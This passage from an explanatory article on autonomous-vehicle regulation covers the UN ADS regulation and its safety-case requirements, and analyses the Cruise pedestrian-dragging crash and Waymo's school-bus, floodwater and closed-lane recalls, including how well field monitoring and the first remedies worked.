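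The safety case has to cover ordinary driving, critical situations and failures of the system. The draft that Consumer Reports reviewed also required the car to handle the boundaries of its operational design domain, if necessary by bringing itself to a low-risk state. Evidence can come from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and manufacturers must show that their test environments are credible. The authority may run its own tests to confirm the claims.

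A manufacturer also needs a *safety management system*, the organisation and processes through which it finds and controls risks. UN News (2026) reports that these systems must be audited and must cover the whole life of the driving system. An audit can show that a company has a process for investigating unfamiliar obstacles, but not that the process has found the important ones.

After approval, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports what it finds. The draft required prompt notice of critical occurrences, follow-up reports on significant events and periodic reports on wider trends. Consumer Reports wanted US rules modelled on the draft to also require manufacturers to report any use of remote assistance, whether the car was outside its ODD, and the distance driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

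Regulators would also like warnings that arrive before a crash. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a register of documents on vehicle regulation, summarises a study that the European Commission presented in October. The study used data from human drivers, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a crash and a stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead identified the crash about 88% of the time. Such an indicator could be very useful for a learned policy, but the measurement has to be reliable. If the car calculates the distance from its own list of detected objects, a near miss with an undetected lorry will look like normal driving.

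### When does the regulation take effect?

The UN Regulation voted on in June was still a draft in the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to the treaty's members, dated 30 July, although many headlines had described it as adopted. The members have six months to object, counted from the notice rather than from the June vote. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on about 30 January 2027.

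By contrast, once the vote establishes a GTR, each country is expected to begin bringing all or part of it into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A country that decides it can't must give the reason in writing. The United States has so far only begun updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027.

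The official guide to both texts is also unfinished. *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the World Forum, schedules it for possible adoption in March 2027. Manufacturers may therefore have to prepare their first safety cases with only a draft of it. The guide explains the requirements and gives examples of evidence. It introduces no new obligations, according to the May draft summarised in UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

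### A bound, or the absence of unreasonable risk?

The regulation requires the absence of unreasonable risk, but not a bound in any of the three senses used here. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft GTR relies on the safety case and prescribes no single performance metric. A session report in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) records that the rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

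A manufacturer can offer a bound as evidence, and the comparison with a competent and careful driver seems to call for a statistical one. But what that comparison means depends on how the manufacturer applies it. Suppose the example car has half as many serious crashes as careful drivers overall, yet hits every overturned lorry, which careful drivers nearly always avoid in daylight. The car passes if the comparison is between overall crash rates, but fails if it has to match a careful driver in each kind of situation.

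The draft guide leaves this choice largely to the manufacturer. A July proposal to amend it, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful driver as a general concept. Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept, may combine several approaches, and need not assume that any one approach is better than the others. This flexibility makes sense for a rule that has to cover buses, robotaxis and private cars, but it also means two authorities could accept quite different arguments about the same weakness. Consumer Reports had asked for objective criteria for the comparison, at least in any US version.

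A crash rate well below the human average doesn't by itself show that a car matches a careful driver, because that average includes careless ones.

Regulators have begun to discuss whether learned policies need their own rules. In October, Japan proposed that the group responsible for the regulation examine end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the paper, Japan sees advantages in these systems' flexibility and lower dependence on detailed maps, but also difficulties in seeing how they reach decisions, reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. Japan wants to identify the issues first, then consider specific requirements before amending the regulation.

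A separate Dutch proposal would have authorities examine how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes to its models. One stated benefit is that authorities wouldn't have to approve a model again after each update. The safety case would then need strong evidence that the company's own tests catch any ability the model loses in retraining.

The British delegation has found that some requirements in the regulation have no matching provision for assessing them, which is a more basic problem. A new working group is due to take up these questions in The Hague from 7 December 2026 and to deliver its amendments by January 2029. Its terms of reference require the rules to stay technology-neutral, which may make it harder to write requirements specifically for end-to-end systems. In the meantime, an authority will judge the example car's safety case under the same text as one for a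 car with a hand-coded planner.

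## What have failures on public roads shown?

The safety-case templates and the UN regulation both rely on developers to find unknown conditions once cars are in service. Four sets of failures in the United States are publicly documented in enough detail to show how well that works. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Since September 2025, Waymo's robotaxis have passed stopped school buses, driven into floodwater and entered freeway lanes closed for roadworks.

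A driving instructor could have named all the conditions in which these failures occurred, and none involved anything as odd as an overturned lorry. Most of what is known about Waymo's failures comes from recall reports that Waymo writes and files with the regulator, so the explanations are the company's own.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman on a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove forward to get out of traffic, dragging her 20 feet (about 6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

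Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why the car had moved off. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from Exponent's report. The system failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. Without those errors, the car would have made an emergency stop. Instead, it classified the crash as a side collision and pulled over, its fallback for that kind of crash.

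Pulling over is sensible after a scraped door, but the fallback relied on the car's own assessment of what had just happened, which is likely to be wrong in an unusual collision. Fault-injection tests would probably not have revealed this problem, because the fallback started promptly and did what its designers intended.

The following month, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to update them so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash. Cruise estimated in its recall report that, without the update, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week would have one every 5 to 50 weeks. General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024, before the cars had returned to driverless service, so nobody found out how well the update worked there.

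### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars did so until an update in August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the lights were still flashing. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

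The feature had not changed, and the hazard came from how it interacted with the new predictions, so testing the feature alone would not have revealed it. STPA's question about commands that end too soon covers this behaviour, but someone would have had to ask it again for the August release and test the whole car beside a stopped bus long enough to see the car move off.

Waymo sent out a correction in November, but on 12 January 2026 another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, in clear daylight on a dry road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant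 answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

The August defect played no evident part in this. The car stopped, requested help because the scene was uncertain, and waited, which is what designers hope a runtime monitor will achieve, but the person who responded gave the wrong answer.

### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept a car in San Antonio into a creek that month. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

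The car had detected the water, so better detection alone might not have helped. Waymo's report doesn't explain why the car slowed instead of stopping. It may have slowed because most water on a road is shallow, and a car that stopped for every large puddle on a fast road would often risk being hit from behind.

The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when those roads were likely to flood. This is an enforced bound, but it works only if somebody knows when a road is likely to flood. On 20 May a storm hit Atlanta and another empty car got stuck. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the streets had flooded before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory. It added that such alerts were only one of its inputs, but did not answer a question about how a car would respond to a burst water main.

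A passenger told the newspaper that her car had tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park. A Waymo agent had to reverse it out, and about 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. If her account is right, the fallback of pulling over took the car into the hazard it was meant to avoid. By 21 May, Waymo had halted service in five cities.

### Closed freeway lanes

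Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six roadworks failures in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes that improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks.

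Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the software by 29 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips elsewhere too and filed another recall. The recall covered 4,488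 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Five cars made the same mistake on one day in Phoenix, and seven did on one day in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat an error, whereas if one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly. A weakness that looks rare when counted per mile can therefore put several cars among the same road workers within hours.

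### The same questions for each case

| | Cruise crash | School buses | Floodwater | Closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the hazard foreseeable? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was the triggering condition known? | Apparently not | Buses yes, the update's effect no | Yes, the car detected it | Yes, from April 2026 at the latest |
| Was it inside the ODD? | Apparently | Apparently | Apparently, until Waymo narrowed the ODD | Freeways yes, closed lanes unclear |
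| Did a monitor or fallback act? | Yes, the car pulled over | In January 2026, remote assistance | The car slowed down | None on record |
| Did the fallback do harm? | Yes, a serious injury | It sent the car past the bus | Possibly, in Atlanta | No fallback on record |

The answers about the operational design domain (ODD) are inferred from the fact that the cars were in ordinary service. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether each school-bus incident fell within the ODD and what had caused it. The recall report covers the cause but not the ODD.

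These failures reflect fairly well on hazard analysis. Before training anything, a team could have listed "moves off after hitting someone", "fails to stay stopped for a school bus" and "enters a closed lane", though it could not have listed the new prediction method that made an old feature misfire.

The ODD was less useful as a protection, because Waymo's restriction on flood-prone roads used forecasts to stand in for the water itself.

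### Was a learned component at fault?

The public records don't settle this for any of the four. Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field blank in all three of the recall reports described here, although its descriptions of the school-bus and roadworks defects include some explanation. Koopman (2024), who analysed the Cruise crash from the published investigation, notes that the public version of Exponent's 86-page technical report is redacted.

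| Failure | What went wrong, as far as the records show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise crash | Perception, the car's estimate of its position, and the choice to pull over | How much of the perception error came from a trained model |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | A change in prediction set off an existing feature | Whether the prediction method, the feature or both were learned |
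| School bus, 12 January 2026 | A remote assistant's wrong answer | Why the car needed to ask, and what the assistant could see |
| Floodwater | The response to water that the car had detected | Whether a rule or a trained model chose that response |
| Closed freeway lanes | Recognition of the roadworks, the priority given to them, or both | Which of these applied to which car |

Maps and operations also contributed. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so Waymo could have kept its cars off those ramps even if the cameras did not detect the signs. Its later remedy includes better identification of planned roadworks and more help from remote staff.

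Most of these cases involve a conflict between two reasonable aims. The Cruise car moved out of the way of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Waymo's cars acted to avoid obstructing a bus that they had to wait for, and on the freeway they sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Training on more pictures of buses or cones wouldn't necessarily correct such errors, because the car may have recognised the object correctly. Requirements for a detector, like those in the traffic-sign example for ISO/PAS 8800, would miss them too. Developers would need a requirement for the whole car, such as "remain stationary until the bus retracts its stop arm", and would need to test every release against it.

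All this is only indirect evidence about an end-to-end policy like the example car's. Waymo's engineers could trace the school-bus failure to an identifiable feature and change its priority. If a single network had learned the same behaviour, there might have been no such feature, and they would have had less reason to believe that retraining had removed the cause.

Neither company has published the safety case for the software involved, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's contained a claim about school buses, or whether anyone reviewed it when the prediction method changed. This matters because Waymo would need a more complete hazard analysis if the claim was missing, but stronger tests if the claim was there and a reviewer accepted it for the August release.

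### From an event to an explanation

Engineers use field monitoring to move scenarios out of SOTIF's unknown hazardous area. Cars record their driving, and staff or software pick out events that look wrong. Engineers group similar events, look for a shared cause, change the software, test the change and send it to the fleet. They then check whether the events stop.

The school-bus recall shows how long the steps can take. Monitoring picked out an event on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Engineers recognised it as the first known example of the defect only after a rise in such events led them to the cause in October. On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and all the affected cars had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week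 that autumn, so the cars covered roughly 16 million miles in that time.

A crash is easy to find in a log because the car registers an impact. A car that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus may leave no such sign, particularly if its software has classed the manoeuvre as correct. People outside Waymo supplied much of the evidence. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report, and Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect. The two counts needn't match, since an incident may have another cause or bring no citation. The cameras provided a check that didn't depend on the car's software, and road workers have no equivalent.

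The authorities also need companies to tell them what happened. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The DMV said this was partly because Cruise had not disclosed, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that its car had dragged the woman.

### Did the first remedy work?

| Failure | First known event | First remedy | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
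| School buses | 22 September 2025 | Software, complete after 56 days | More incidents, including those of January 2026 |
| Floodwater | 20 April 2026 | Operating limits, the same day | Cars stuck in Atlanta 30 days later |
| Closed lanes, Phoenix | 11 April 2026 | Freeway restrictions, then operational changes | Seven cars in closed lanes on 18 May |
| Closed lanes, Bay Area | 18 May 2026 | Software, complete after 42 days | Three cars in a closed lane on 5 November |

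Waymo's first remedy did not end the hazard in any of these cases, though the remedies may have had some effect. Waymo said that the November 2025 update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. However, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) cited a report from the Austin school district of five more incidents that month. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, which Waymo was still distributing until 17 November.

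In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents came after the update. That could be true even if the weekly rate had dropped by more than half, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months and the inquiry came almost a year after the correction. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, but schools were closed for part of that time and a violation is cited only if somebody notices it, so the true rate is still unclear.

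The January incident suggests a more general reason why first remedies disappoint. Engineers can completely correct the defect identified in a recall report, and the car can still create the same hazard through a different cause. To know whether children are safer, Waymo has to count every time one of its cars passes a stopped bus, whatever the cause, and divide by the number of stopped buses its cars encounter. In its information request, NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for each vehicle.

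### Are recalls a sign that the process works?

Waymo described its November 2026 recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. There are good arguments for this view. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus defect or the closed freeway lanes, and within a day it restricted driving where flooding was likely. A software correction also reaches every car in the fleet, while no equivalent exists for the five human drivers who passed the same bus in Austin. Waymo's crash record shows far fewer injuries than human drivers cause, and it includes the months when cars with these defects were on the road.

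Some conditions are also hard to find except through failures on public roads. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A team might list "officer directing traffic" as a condition and still not think of that sequence. Waymo completed the correction on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

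The objection is that the public bore the risk of discovery. Children getting off a bus and people repairing a freeway had not agreed to take part in a test, and the absence of collisions may be partly luck. The objection is strongest for well-known hazards like these, where it seems to outweigh the defence. Waymo could have parked a school bus on a test track, or closed a lane with cones, before every release. It may have done so, but then the tests failed to predict what the cars would do on the road, which would be a different concern.

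Developers need not wait until they have found every rare condition, since the heavy tail of such conditions would keep them waiting indefinitely. They can expose fewer people to risk while they learn, by releasing an update to a few cars first or by keeping a driver in the car. California's ban applies this approach to freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Meanwhile, Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.
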